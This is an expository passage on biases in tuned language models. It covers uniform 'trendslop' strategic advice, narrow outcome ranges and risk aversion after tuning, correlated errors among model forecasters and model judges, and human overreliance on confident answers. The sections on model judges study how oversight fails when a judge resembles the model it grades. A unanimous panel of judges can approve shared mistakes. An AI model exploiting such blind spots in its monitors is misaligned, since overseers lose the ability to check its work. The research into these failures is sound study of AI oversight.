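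Levina reports in a summary, *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, that the models chose the same fashionable strategies almost uniformly across thousands of simulations. Rogelberg (2026) puts the number at 15,000 in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. Nearly all the models favoured standing out, focusing on the long term and assisting workers. Their answers differed on whether a company should explore new opportunities or make better use of what it already does, and ChatGPT tended to favour exploring.

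Rogelberg reports that the preferences often persisted when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons. The researchers also varied the type of company, from start-ups to conglomerates. The University of Duisburg-Essen says that detailed descriptions of a company reduced the bias only modestly. None of the three summaries gives percentages for these effects, so they don't show how often a change in the company's circumstances changed the advice.

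Recommending the same strategy to every company is a fault only if the best choice differs between companies. Suppose standing out is the better strategy for 80 companies in 100. An adviser who always recommends it is right 80 times. Varying the advice at random would lower that number, so variety helps only when it reflects real differences between the companies.

Researchers would need cases in which the better strategy is known to measure how much uniform advice hurts a model's performance. Rogelberg describes a weaker test, in which the researchers expected advice to vary if it was based on the details of each situation. That expectation is reasonable for some choices, such as whether to put the long term first, since a company that will run out of cash next month probably shouldn't. For others, such as whether to assist workers or replace them, one answer might suit most of the companies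 in the test.

A model forced to choose can also favor an option because of its position in the list. Columbia Business School describes an experiment with 5,447 prompts in which AI systems picked the first option 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased system. Combining answers to randomly varied prompts brought the figure down to 50.01% for ChatGPT and 50.06% for Llama. If researchers don't vary the order of the options, they can mistake this bias for a preference for a particular strategy.

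When the models in the trendslop study were not forced to choose between two options, they often recommended both. The University of Duisburg-Essen calls this a trap, because a company that tries to be both distinctive and cheap may end up with unclear priorities. It attributes the models' preferences to their training texts, where words such as "differentiation" have positive associations and "commodification" has negative ones. If that is correct, the preferences may come from pretraining, and preference tuning may have added little.

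Brand recommendations show a similar pattern. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek had stable favourites on a wide range of topics. On at least half the topics, all three put their favourite among their top five recommendations more than 80% of the time, regardless of who asked or how they phrased the question. But a favourite takes up only one of the five places, so this doesn't show that users see few alternatives.

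None of this measures outcome spread. A model could match its recommendations carefully to each café owner and still promise all of them success.

### Two reasons for cautious advice

A model that recommends safe options may still understate the spread of outcomes, because cautious advice can come from strong risk aversion as well as from a high estimate of risk.

Suppose u(y) measures how satisfied a café owner would be with a result y, and C is the certain amount that the owner would accept in place of the uncertain result. C is then the value of the café to that owner, and u(C) equals the average of u(y). Approximating both sides near the mean result, μ, gives

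u(μ) + u′(μ)(C − μ) ≈ u(μ) + ½ × u″(μ) × σ²,

where σ² is the variance. Solving for C gives

C ≈ μ − ½ × λ × σ², with λ = −u″(μ) / u′(μ).

The value is the mean minus half the risk aversion, λ, times the variance. Risk aversion is positive if each additional dollar matters less to the owner than the one before.

The table applies this to the café from the earlier example, with amounts in thousands of dollars.

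| Adviser | Estimated mean | Estimated variance | λ | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, mild dislike of risk | 11 | 1,449 | 0.01 | +3.8 |
| Accurate, stronger dislike of risk | 11 | 1,449 | 0.02 | −3.5 |
| Overestimates the variance | 11 | 2,898 | 0.01 | −3.5 |
| Underestimates the mean | 3.75 | 1,449 | 0.01 | −3.5 |
| Ignores the extreme results, very strong dislike of risk | 10 | 400 | 0.0675 | −3.5 |

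The last four advisers would all tell the owner not to open the café. The final one greatly underestimates the variance, like the adviser in the original example. The owner could tell these advisers apart only by asking what results they expect and how likely each result is.

### Tests of risk-taking in 50 models

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 models five tests of their willingness to take risks and repeated each test 100 times. In two of the tests, the models described their own attitude, first by choosing a label and then by giving a number from 0 to 10. In the other three they made choices about money, and the prompts stated the odds or the spread:

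- how much of $10 to bet, with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it
- which of six gambles to take, given the mean and standard deviation of each
- how to divide $100 between a share fund and government bonds, given the average return and standard deviation of each

The models ranged from betting everything to betting nothing. Models with better safety ratings tended to be more cautious, but safety rank explained only 8% to 9% of the differences in rank on two of the tests.

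The researchers then used 178 examples to tune five models to be harmless, helpful and honest. The method, which they call alignment, was supervised fine-tuning, so the results are not evidence about preference tuning. The effect was largest for Mistral 7B, which had already had some post-training.

| Test | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks, 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
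| Amount bet out of $10 | $5.65 | $1.05 |
| Choice of gamble, from 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Investment in the share fund, 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

We can estimate the change in λ from the six gambles, each of which pays one of two amounts with equal probability. The second pays $24 or $36, so its mean is 30, its variance is 36, and its value is 30 − 18λ. The third pays $20 or $44, so its value is 32 − 72λ. The second is better than the third if λ is above 2/54, or 0.037. Comparing the other gambles in the same way shows that the second is the best of the six when λ is between 0.037 and 0.111, and the fourth is the best when λ is between 0.016 and 0.022.

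If the averages in the table reflect typical choices, Mistral moved from the fourth gamble to the second, and its λ rose by a factor of at least 1.7. The prompt stated every standard deviation, so the model didn't have to estimate the spread, and the change therefore suggests it became more risk-averse.

The betting test shows something less orderly. The mean gain from a bet of x dollars is 0.155x and the variance is about 2.71x², so the value is

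0.155x − ½ × λ × 2.71x².

For a small enough bet, the first term is always larger than the second, so someone who follows the formula should bet at least a little, however much they dislike risk. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the available money to $100, Mistral's average bet was $58.75 before tuning and zero afterwards. This looks more like refusing to gamble than weighing gains against risks.

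Instructions didn't always undo the caution. With $10 available, the tuned Mistral bet nothing even when told to love risk. But a version tuned only for harmlessness bet $9.00 when told to love risk and $0.10 when told to avoid it, a wider gap than before any of this tuning, when the bets were $8.16 and $1.78. That version's caution was a default that a user could change, like some of the one-sided defaults in the experiments by Dierking and colleagues.

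Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10% improvement on questions about ethics lowers a model's willingness to take risks by 2% to 8%. The estimate rests on only five models. Mistral had the largest improvement in ethics and one of the largest drops in risk-taking, while GPT-4o barely changed on either. Mistral's score on a test of recognizing sentiment also fell from 70% to 17%, so the tuning changed more than its ethics. Tuning the same models on an equally small set of unrelated answers would help show whether the ethical content caused the drop in risk-taking.

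### Lower forecasts of company spending

In another experiment, the models had to estimate something the prompt didn't state. Versions of Mistral used transcripts of S&P 500 companies' earnings calls from 2015 to 2019 to predict whether each company's capital spending would rise or fall over the next year. Ouyang and colleagues scored the answers from 1 for a substantial increase to −1 for a substantial decrease. The average score was 0.124 before tuning, 0.050 after tuning for harmlessness and 0.001 after tuning for all three qualities.

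The researchers conclude that too much tuning makes forecasts overly conservative. But "no change" and "no information is provided" both counted as 0, so an average near zero could also mean the model had stopped making predictions. Even if the model did expect less spending, its estimate of the mean would be lower, as with the fourth adviser in the café table. The models gave a direction without a range, so the experiment doesn't show whether tuning changed the spread they expected.

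The evidence that moderate tuning improved the forecasts is also weak. In regressions predicting later spending, the coefficient was 0.53 for scores from the version tuned for honesty and 0.06 for scores from the untuned version. But a coefficient gets larger when the scores carry the same information over a narrower range, and the regressions explained 87.3% of the variation in spending whichever version's scores were used.

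### Scenarios without probabilities

In scenario planning, an organization writes several contrasting accounts of the future and prepares for each one. Planners at the oil company Shell, for example, had worked through a disruption of oil supplies before the 1973 embargo. A scenario has to be possible but doesn't have to be likely, and planners usually treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible.

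This makes it hard to judge outcome spread from scenarios. A café owner who treated the four possible results in the earlier example as equally likely would calculate a standard deviation of about $55,000 instead of the true $38,000. A list that left out the two extreme results would make the spread look too small.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) generates scenarios with a planning program instead of a language model. An analyst specifies the actors, the events that could happen and the features of the future that matter. The program searches the possible sequences of events up to a fixed length and returns one scenario for each distinct outcome. It doesn't rank outcomes by likelihood, so it doesn't favor familiar futures over strange ones.

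In one test against later events, the program started from the relations among six countries on January 1, 2021 and could use up to five events. Its scenarios included wars between 5 of the 15 possible pairs of countries. Three wars broke out among these countries over the next five years, and the scenarios included all three. Five pairs picked at random would include all three only about 2% of the time.

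However, a random choice is easy to beat, because some of the countries were already hostile to each other. The researchers also built the program after the wars had happened, so hindsight may have influenced their choice of countries and events. In a second test, on shipping, the scenarios included the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea starting in December 2023, but not the halts in production that followed in January 2024.

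Researchers could also check language models' scenarios against later events in this way. They could measure how many of those events appear in a model's scenarios and how many scenarios it took to include them. To measure outcome spread, they would also have to ask the model for the probability of each scenario.

### Scenarios written by people and by models

*Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (Kozachek, 2023) compared models' scenarios with 1,080 human ones about the future of Europe, taken from public institutions' reports. Kozachek fine-tuned GPT-3 on the human scenarios, in a shorter and a longer version, and gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 examples in the prompt. Each model then wrote 1,080 one-sentence scenarios on subjects such as education and ecology.

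| Source | Different words in the whole set | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4,002 | 148 |
| GPT-3, shorter fine-tuning | 2,834 | 162 |
| GPT-3, longer fine-tuning | 1,820 | 104 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2,331 | 135 |
| GPT-4 | 2,261 | 128 |

GPT-4's scenarios used 44% fewer distinct words than the human ones but were only 14% shorter, so length doesn't explain most of the difference. For GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the sampling settings may explain some of the difference, because they limited each choice of token to the most likely candidates, which together made up half of the probability.

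In a survey, 42 experts judged samples from each set without knowing the source. They generally couldn't tell human scenarios from machine ones, and on average the human scenarios got the lowest ratings for seeming human. Individual machine scenarios can therefore seem convincing even though the set as a whole has less variety. The ratings don't measure how plausible or extreme the events were.

When Kozachek asked for ecology scenarios for 2030, 2040 and 2050, GPT-3.5 wrote the same sentence about renewable hydrogen for all three years, and GPT-4 changed only the details. Uncertainty normally increases further into the future. If changes from year to year were independent and equally variable, a forecast made in 2023 would have almost four times as much variance for 2050 as for 2030. Repeating one scenario for every date hides this increase, but it doesn't show what range the models would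 have given if asked.

Kozachek's experiment can't show whether preference tuning reduced the variety of the scenarios, because it compares three models that were each prepared differently and doesn't compare a base model with its own tuned versions. The models are also several generations old.

Studies of fiction are more recent and found a similar lack of variety. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories that people and models wrote from the same prompts, and found that the models' stories were much more alike. This held across model families, sizes and kinds of post-training. *Echoes in AI* (2025) found that plot developments in machine-written stories often reappeared when models generated new versions, while those in human stories were usually rare or absent in the models' output.

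The same habit could lead a model to leave unusual events out of the scenarios it writes. But a writer can choose any plot, and no real distribution shows how often each one should occur.

### Options and odds that nobody requested

Advice can also leave out alternatives, such as the market stall that the café owner could open instead. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* describes a randomized trial in which 305 MBA students worked on a strategic decision, some with help from a language model. The help led students to come up with more alternatives, but those alternatives had less strategic focus when the students also used the model to define the problem. The trial is not evidence that models generally reduce the number of options people consider, but a longer list of options doesn't show how widely the results of each one could vary.

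To learn whether ordinary advice understates the spread of outcomes, researchers would have to count how often replies mention a chance of failure, a worst case or a range when the user hasn't asked for one, and compare those figures with actual results. None of the experiments on advice, strategy or scenarios described here did this.

*OptimismBench* (2026) suggests a way to test whether a model's positive tone extends to its probability estimates. The model reads 60 everyday scenarios, including product launches and franchising, and separately estimates the probability of a good result and of a bad one. The two answers should add up to 100%. If a model gave the café a 65% chance of making money and a 25% chance of losing it, its answers would be inconsistent because they add up to only 90%. But answers of 75% and 25% would pass the test, even though this café is as likely to lose money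 as to make it.

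## When several models agree: forecasting markets and model judges

Someone who doubts one model's forecast can ask several models and see whether they agree. Developers do something similar when they use language models as judges to grade or compare other models' answers. Agreement is strong evidence only if the models tend to make different mistakes. If they make the same ones, ten matching answers can make a forecast or verdict look much more certain than it is.

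### Ten copies in a market

Begin and colleagues simulated prediction markets, in which traders buy shares that pay out if an answer is correct. The traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose post-training included direct preference optimization (DPO). They traded on questions from TruthfulQA, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

An automated market maker set the price of the first answer at

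exp(q₁/b) / (exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b)),

where q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of shares sold in each answer and b, which was 100, controls how slowly prices move. Each trader began with $100 and kept its gains and losses over 50 questions. The traders took turns for three rounds per question. On its turn, a trader saw the prices, picked an answer and stated its confidence. If the confidence was higher than the price, it bought shares with a fraction of its money equal to the difference.

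The final price is the market's probability estimate. Suppose three traders with $100 each are 95% confident in the same wrong answer. The first spends $45, which raises the price from 50% to 68%. The second raises it to 76% and the third to 80%, even if both are only repeating the first trader's mistake.

The market answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. That difference is within the margin of error, and two other runs of the ten-trader market scored 68.0% and 70.4%, so the market had no clear effect on accuracy. Markets with 5, 20 or 40 traders did no better.

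To see why, the researchers recorded which questions each trader got wrong and calculated the correlation between each pair of traders' errors. The average was 0.70, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Seeing the same prices could have pushed the traders towards agreement, but copies that answered separately still had correlations of 0.59 and 0.65 in two tests.

### What ten forecasters are worth

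Suppose N forecasters estimate the same quantity. Each one's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error combines N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

Var(average) = (Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²) / N² = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

For M independent forecasters, the variance would be σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

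M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

As N grows, M approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Error correlation | 5 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 40 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 40 | none |
| 0.40 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Suppose ten models estimate the mean first-year result of cafés like the one in the earlier example, and each estimate is typically off by $20,000. If the errors were independent, the average of the ten would typically be off by about $6,300. If the errors had a correlation of 0.70, it would be off by about $17,100. An owner who assumed independence would put a range around the average that was 2.7 times too narrow. Neither range would cover the much larger spread of a single café's results.

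The formula is only an approximate guide to these markets, which weight traders by their money and confidence. It also assumes that the errors average to zero. If every model overestimates the café's profit by $10,000, averaging more of their estimates won't remove that error.

### The effect of preference tuning

Begin and colleagues then compared models saved after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the same models after DPO. The table shows the error correlation between copies of each model.

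| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Increase | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 64.4% to 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 67.9% to 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 54.3% to 58.8% |

Each DPO model started from the weights of its paired SFT model, so these comparisons are some of the best evidence for an effect of preference tuning itself. For ten copies of the larger Tulu model, the effective number fell from 1.9 after SFT to 1.3 after DPO. The increase for the Princeton pair is less reliable, because the SFT model was barely better than guessing, and random guesses have uncorrelated errors. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raised the smaller Tulu model's correlation by a further 0.03, which is within the margin of error.

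These correlations are all between copies of one model, which limits what they show. Let w be the probability that the model gets a particular question wrong, and let w̄ be its average over all questions. If two copies answer independently, the correlation between their errors is

ρ = Var(w) / (w̄ × (1 − w̄)).

The correlation is 1 for a model that always fails on the same 30% of questions and always succeeds on the rest, and 0 for a model with a 30% chance of failing on every question. It therefore rises when a model's answers vary less between samples, as earlier experiments found they do after tuning. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54, with little change in accuracy.

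The controls show that preference tuning makes copies of a model poor substitutes for independent forecasters, but not that it makes models from different developers share more mistakes.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Using different models helps, but their errors are still correlated. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 between models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM families, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, helped almost as much, lowering their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. These correlations may be inflated because they were measured on TruthfulQA, whose questions target misconceptions that models could have learned from the same texts.

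Models also often make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 such questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

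More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. This may be partly because strong models mostly fail on questions with one very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key.

The best comparison of how much different models agree before and after post-training comes from hiring. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had the base and post-trained versions of ten models choose between pairs of invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The correlation between two models' choices, averaged over versions of an applicant with different names and ages, was 0.377 higher after post-training.

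Some of this agreement is probably desirable. Measures of how well the applicants' skills, degrees and job titles matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models'. But the post-trained models were 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose older applicants, and the share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models usually rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

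Bone and colleagues had no record of which applicant was better, so they could not separate shared errors from shared good judgment. They also did not isolate the effect of preference tuning. In Olmo 3, the one model family with intermediate checkpoints, the age bias grew during SFT, which also produced the largest improvement in matching applicants to jobs.

### When a judge resembles the model it judges

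Shared errors can also mislead a single judge. Suppose a judge and another model each answer 100 questions with four options. The judge gets 70 right and the model gets 60 right, including 50 that both get right. Both are wrong on 20 questions, and on 12 of those they choose the same wrong answer. If the judge treats its own answers as the key, it scores the model at 62%. If they had matched on only one in three of the questions both got wrong, as expected by chance, the score would be about 57%.

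Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to grade the others. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong whenever its own answer is wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

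κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. In the example, it is 0.7 × 0.6 for correct answers plus 0.3 × 0.4 / 3 for matching wrong ones, or 0.46. The observed agreement is 0.62, so κ is 0.30. The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to every option.

The researchers tested nine judges and 39 other models on 8,707 difficult questions. They measured the similarity between judges and models from their multiple-choice answers, then had the judges mark written answers to the same questions as right or wrong without an answer key. The correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models it judged averaged 0.84. The correlations were still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy, since better models might both earn higher scores and resemble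 the judges more.

Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5 7B's 41%.

Similarity also matters when one model supervises another's training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more when its errors had been less like its supervisor's, but controlling for the difference in accuracy made this relationship much weaker. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. These are correlations, since nobody has yet made a model less similar to others without also changing its abilities.

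### Nine judges and a unanimous verdict

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much an overseer should trust a panel of model judges when it unanimously approves another model's answer. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 cases was the most common answer among 100 people.

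The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that above 2.6. The majority was right in 72.0% of cases, barely more than the best single judge (71.8%). If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right in about 94% of cases.

The nine judges were unanimous in 319 cases and wrong in 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

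Choosing judges from different companies did not prevent this. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Some apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the judges were worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, where they chose between a better and a worse answer.

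A panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product information with a panel of 21 judges that used different models and prompts. Together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed each of its members. In Kohli's main test, the majority was also right more often when the judges were unanimous (90.9% of cases) than when they were split (63.1%).

How strongly agreement between judges supports a verdict depends on how often they make the same errors. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so the odds that a unanimous verdict is right are 64 to 1. If they always make the same errors, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as for one judge.

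### The scores a judge almost gave

A single judge's verdict can also hide uncertainty. When a model grades an answer from 1 to 9, it assigns a probability to each score, but the user normally sees only one score. Suppose it gives the first of two answers a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 2, and the second a 100% chance of a 6. The first answer ranks higher if we compare the most likely scores, 7 and 6, but lower if we compare the averages, 5 and 6, because the average takes account of the chance that the first answer is poor.

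*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether a model judge's most likely score or its probability-weighted average score better matched human preferences. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, when models scored answers one at a time without explaining themselves first, using the average raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Much of the advantage came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores were equal for 17% of pairs, and the average picked the better answer in 72% of those.

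When the judges wrote an explanation before scoring, their scores became more concentrated but no more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores fell from 0.103 to 0.039, while the accuracy of its average scores fell from 88.0% to 87.4%. Llama's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. When the judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, explanations usually helped the smaller models.

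### Stable verdicts and correct ones

A tuned model can repeat one answer even when it assigns substantial probability to others, so asking a judge the same question again may not reveal its uncertainty. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates the variation between repeated calls from the variation caused by rewording the request or reversing the order of the two answers. It covers six judges and more than a million judgments.

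Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the variation between repeated calls to Qwen3.6 27B from 0.354 to 0.006, but the effect of rewording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. At a temperature of 1, a judge may vary between two answers under every wording, whereas at 0 it may consistently give one answer under half the wordings and the other under the rest. Someone who repeats a single wording at 0 will then see perfect agreement and miss the effect of rewording.

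Even a judge that is consistent across wordings can be wrong. Feng and colleagues split a judge's average squared error into two parts:

E‖V − y‖² = E‖V − p‖² + ‖p − y‖².

Here V is the judge's verdict, p is its average verdict and y is the correct one, each written as a list of shares for the possible answers. The first part measures inconsistency, and the second measures how far the average verdict is from the correct one. Suppose a judge must choose between the narrow and wide ranges for the café, and the wide one is correct. A judge that picks the wide range 60% of the time has an error of 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80. A judge that always picks the narrow range has no inconsistency, but its error is 0 + 2 = 2.

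Real judges can be consistently biased too. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, three of which appear below. Position bias is how far the win rate for answers in one position is from 50%. The last column shows agreement with the correct verdicts on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

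| Judge | Agreement with itself | Position bias | Agreement with correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.841 |

The most consistent judge of the three was the least accurate, and the other two were almost as consistent.

Consistency does make a judge easier to audit. An auditor can reproduce a stable verdict, then change one feature of the request at a time to find out what the verdict depends on. With an erratic judge, each of those tests takes many calls. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, Qwen judged pairs of answers at a temperature of 0 in groups of four calls, two for each order of the answers. Its votes split evenly in 929 groups, and in 905 of those it chose whichever answer came first every time. Reversing the order exposed this bias, so an overseer could treat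 those cases as undecided.

How such ties are scored affects whether consistency seems to help. Lowering Qwen's temperature raised the share of ties from 19% to 39%. Its measured accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points if ties counted as no decision and rose by 8.0 points if a coin flip settled them, though neither change was clearly different from zero.

### What an overseer should measure

Before relying on a panel, an overseer should test the judges on cases with known answers and calculate the correlation between their errors. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 cases. The test should also include the model under review, since a judge that makes the same mistakes as the model will tend to approve them. Kim and colleagues recommend checking every pairing of judge and model against correct answers.

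The correlation between judges' errors can predict how much a panel will improve accuracy. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries by sampling one model several times. Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points from the juries' actual accuracy. Predictions that used the error correlation were off by less than 1 point, although the researchers estimated the correlation from the juries' own votes. For Qwen3 judges on one dataset, the correlation was at least 0.94, and increasing the jury from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

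Known answers are hardest to get where oversight matters most, such as on work that people cannot easily check. The overseer then has to measure the correlation between models on easier cases and hope that it holds on harder ones. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. This is mildly reassuring, but people already knew the answers to all of those questions.

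The overseer should also compare each judge's stated confidence with how often it is right. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) did this for 14 models on JudgeBench in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, and found an expected calibration error of 0.39 for GPT-4o, 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for Qwen3 235B. An overseer who accepted every verdict with stated confidence above 90% would therefore approve many more mistakes with some judges than with others.

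A correction to a judge's confidence that works on one task may not work on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested this with 13 mostly small judges and eight kinds of task. A correction fitted to a different task did harm in 34% of cases, while a simpler correction fitted to just 16 labelled examples from the new task did harm in 9%. The two corrections used different formulas, so the source of the examples may not explain the whole difference. For café forecasts, the labelled examples would be small businesses that have already completed their first year and whose accounts the judges did not see in training.

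## Using a tuned model's advice in a decision

A range that is too narrow harms someone who relies on it to set aside money, sign a lease or turn down another offer. How much harm it does depends on the decision, and in some decisions it does none.

### What a narrow range costs

Suppose a model forecasts that a contract will bring a firm $100,000, with a standard deviation of $20,000. The firm has to pay out $100,000 whatever happens, so it wants a cash reserve that covers the shortfall 95% of the time. If the result follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), it has a 5% chance of falling more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so the firm sets aside 1.645 × $20,000, or about $33,000.

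Now suppose that the model's 90% ranges really contain the result 75% of the time, which is about what Qin and Andriushchenko found for GPT-5.4. The stated range extends 1.645 stated standard deviations on either side of the mean. A range that contains 75% of a normal distribution extends only 1.150 true ones. Both describe the same distance, so the true standard deviation is

$20,000 × 1.645 / 1.150 ≈ $28,600.

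The $33,000 reserve now runs out 12.5% of the time instead of 5%. The firm needs about $47,000 to bring the risk back to 5%. The proportional error grows as the firm aims for a lower risk.

| Intended risk | Reserve based on the stated deviation | Actual risk | Reserve needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $33,000 | 12.5% | $47,000 |
| 1% | $47,000 | 5.2% | $67,000 |
| 0.1% | $62,000 | 1.5% | $88,000 |

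This calculation assumes that the ranges are centred correctly. Coverage could also be 75% if the standard deviation is correct but the mean is wrong by about $19,000. If the forecast is too high by that amount, the $33,000 reserve fails about 25% of the time. If it is too low by that amount, the reserve fails about 0.5% of the time. A firm that knows only the coverage of past ranges can't tell which of these risks it faces.

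The two errors can also occur together. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models' forecasts of short-term stock returns were too optimistic on average. The forecasts also understated extreme gains, so their ranges were too narrow.

The error often doesn't change the choice. A firm that already has $60,000 in the bank can cover either reserve. A firm deciding whether to sell the contract can use the earlier formula, which values an uncertain result at its mean minus half the risk aversion times the variance. With a risk aversion of 0.02 (in thousands of dollars), the contract is worth $96,000 at the stated standard deviation and about $91,800 at the true one. With either standard deviation, the firm should keep the contract if offered $80,000 and sell it if offered $98,000. Using the stated one would lead to the wrong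 choice only if the offer were between $91,800 and $96,000.

### How people respond to confident advice

Experiments suggest that many people accept confident wording as it stands, though a careful user could widen a range before relying on it. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. Every participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, paired with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on each reply or look up the answer.

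The researchers separately measured how often models were wrong when using strengtheners, which are phrases that express near certainty. They multiplied this error rate by the rate at which people relied on such answers to estimate how often someone would rely on a confident answer that was wrong.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a strengthened reply | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
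| GPT-4o's strengthened answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated reliance on a wrong answer | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, which made more mistakes, the last figure ranged from 25% in English to 55% in Japanese. Neither Llama model was noticeably more accurate when it sounded sure, so their wording didn't help users decide which answers to check.

Hedging reduced people's reliance on an answer, but less in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o hedged in most of its Japanese answers, and the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues conclude that the extra hedging doesn't protect Japanese speakers. Their estimate can't establish that, because it covers only confidently worded answers and ignores how rarely a model gives them. It also combines reliance on geography questions with error rates from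 a different test, although people might rely less on a confident answer that looks wrong.

Seeing a model's answers can also make people more confident in their own. In an experiment with 1,364 participants, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that people became more confident after seeing a model's answer, and that the increase was especially clear when they also saw the model's stated confidence. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people randomly assigned to receive AI advice grew more confident in the AI, while the confidence of people who worked alone stayed more stable. These increases are harmful only to the extent that they exceed the improvement in accuracy.

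However, people move only part of the way towards the AI's figure. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated that forecasters moved 65% of the way from their initial forecast to the advice when it came from an AI presented as the company's, and 55% when it came from a personal AI or a human expert. Someone who first forecast $80,000 and then saw the company AI's $100,000 would settle on about $93,000. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 71% for the human expert, so they don't show that people trust AI more than experts.

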